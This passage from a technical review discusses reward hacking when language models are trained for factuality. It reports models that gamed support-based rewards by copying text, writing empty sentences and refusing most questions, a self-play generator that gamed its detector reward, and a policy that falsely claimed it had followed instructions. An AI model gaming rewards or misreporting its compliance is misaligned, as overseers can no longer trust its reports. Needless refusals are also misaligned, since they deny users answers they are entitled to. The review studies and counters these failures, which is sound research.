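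If the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of the model's own, and the model copies a share $\rho$ of its sentences, the reward is

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

For example, with $s_a=0.85$ and $s_c=0.96$, switching from no copying to complete copying raises the reward from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

The table shows what Qwen3.5-9B learned from this reward and from two attempts to prevent copying. Exact match measures how often the reference answers appear in the response.

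| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Share of supported sentences | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6 |
| Same, with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The plain reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers became much less useful. The KL penalty stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model refused most questions, and many of its remaining sentences were empty, such as "The song was released."

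Pham and colleagues' correction, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives credit only to sentences that pass three tests. Less than half of the sentence's words may come from passages copied word for word, in runs of five words or more. The checker must not accept the sentence from the question alone, which rules out empty statements. And the passages must support it. If the checker gives a probability $p$ that they do, a sentence that passes the first two tests earns

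$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right),$$

which is 0 at $p=0.5$, 0.49 at $p=0.7$ and 0.85 at $p=0.9$.

The new method also changes the training update by comparing each sentence with every other sentence the model wrote for the same question, across all its answers. Ordinary training gives every sentence in an answer the same weight, so it rewards a copied sentence when the sentences around it are good.

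Pham and colleagues tested four models on five datasets. After training, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and they wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the models copied less, refused less and wrote fewer empty sentences. Human annotators found a smaller but significant improvement for Llama 3.1 8B, whose share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

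Replacing the graded credit with yes-or-no credit raised the error rate on all five datasets. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, but graded credit does less harm here because copied and empty sentences get no credit, however confident the checker is. Which answers can be rewarded seems to matter more than whether the reward is graded.

The correction is also incomplete. It counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, and the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain an answer.

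### The same pressure when training a detector

A detector can also be reward-hacked during its own training. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model against each other. One copy, the generator, reads a document and a question and tries to write a hallucinated answer that is hard to detect. The other, the detector, then trains on these answers mixed with faithful ones.

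The team ran the detector ten times on each of the generator's answers and recorded the share $a$ of runs that flagged the answer. The generator's reward was $1-a$, except that it received 0 if no run flagged the answer. An answer flagged in one of the ten runs therefore received 0.9.

The generator learned to give faithful answers, which the detector rarely flags. This would badly harm the detector, because the system labels everything the generator writes as hallucinated, including the faithful answers. The team then rewarded an answer only if it omitted the known correct answer or named something found in neither the document nor the question. The generator switched to refusals and empty answers, which also omit the correct answer, so the team gave those a reward of −1.

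The team reported that the generator's average reward was 1.0 without the checks for real hallucinations, although the published formula allows at most 0.9. In a very small sample that the team inspected by hand, none of the ten answers produced without these checks was a hallucination, compared with nine out of ten with all the safeguards.

The resulting detectors improved on RAGTruth. F1 for the version that writes out its reasoning rose from 70.1 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 74.3 after three rounds of self-play. In a separate experiment on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets that includes a relabelled part of RAGTruth, average F1 rose from 82.5 to 84.4 over two rounds. With the generator kept fixed, average F1 rose to 83.3 in the first round and fell to 73.6 in the second.

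The detector may have learned to recognize the fixed generator's habits, which could explain the fall. Self-play doesn't fully remove that risk, because the hallucinated answers come from the trained generator and the faithful ones from the original model. A detector could still learn to tell the two models' answers apart, much as a word counter could separate HaluEval's true and false answers.

### Which failures retrieval removes

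Outside evidence works best against a model that merely claims to have done well. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) compared several judges for training a model, which they tested on instructions such as word limits. After training with one judge that only reads answers, 56 of the model's 541 answers explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, up from one before training. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72% to 63%. With judges that could run a program to count words or letters, which a claim of compliance can't change, at most two answers made such claims, and the share rose to 76%. After training with a second judge that only reads, only one answer made such a claim, so reading alone doesn't always cause the problem.

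However, the tool has to be able to check the kind of fact in question. Running code, for example, can't establish where Barack Obama was born. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to run code. On RewardBench 2, it scored 84.1% in mathematics, where GPT-4.1 scored 65.2%, but only 64.8% in factuality, where GPT-4.1 scored 82.9%.

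Retrieval can supply that fact. If the search finds it and the judge follows it, a model can no longer earn the reward by stating the wrong birthplace confidently or under a neat heading, which removes the most direct benefit of sounding right.

But checking an answer's claims against retrieved documents doesn't show which claims the answer should have made. A refusal, a copied sentence and a true remark about something else can all pass this check, so adding retrieval rewards a model less for sounding right and more for saying only what is safe. In TrustSwap, reinforcement learning made verifiers more sensitive to source labels. A model trained against such a verifier might also learn the shortcut of citing any source labeled HIGH, though none of these studies tested that.

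Developers can catch safe but useless answers only by measuring something the reward leaves out. In the copying experiment, the reward of 98.9 looked like a success, but exact match had fallen from 45.5 to 27.6. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting relevance, the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside any factuality score.
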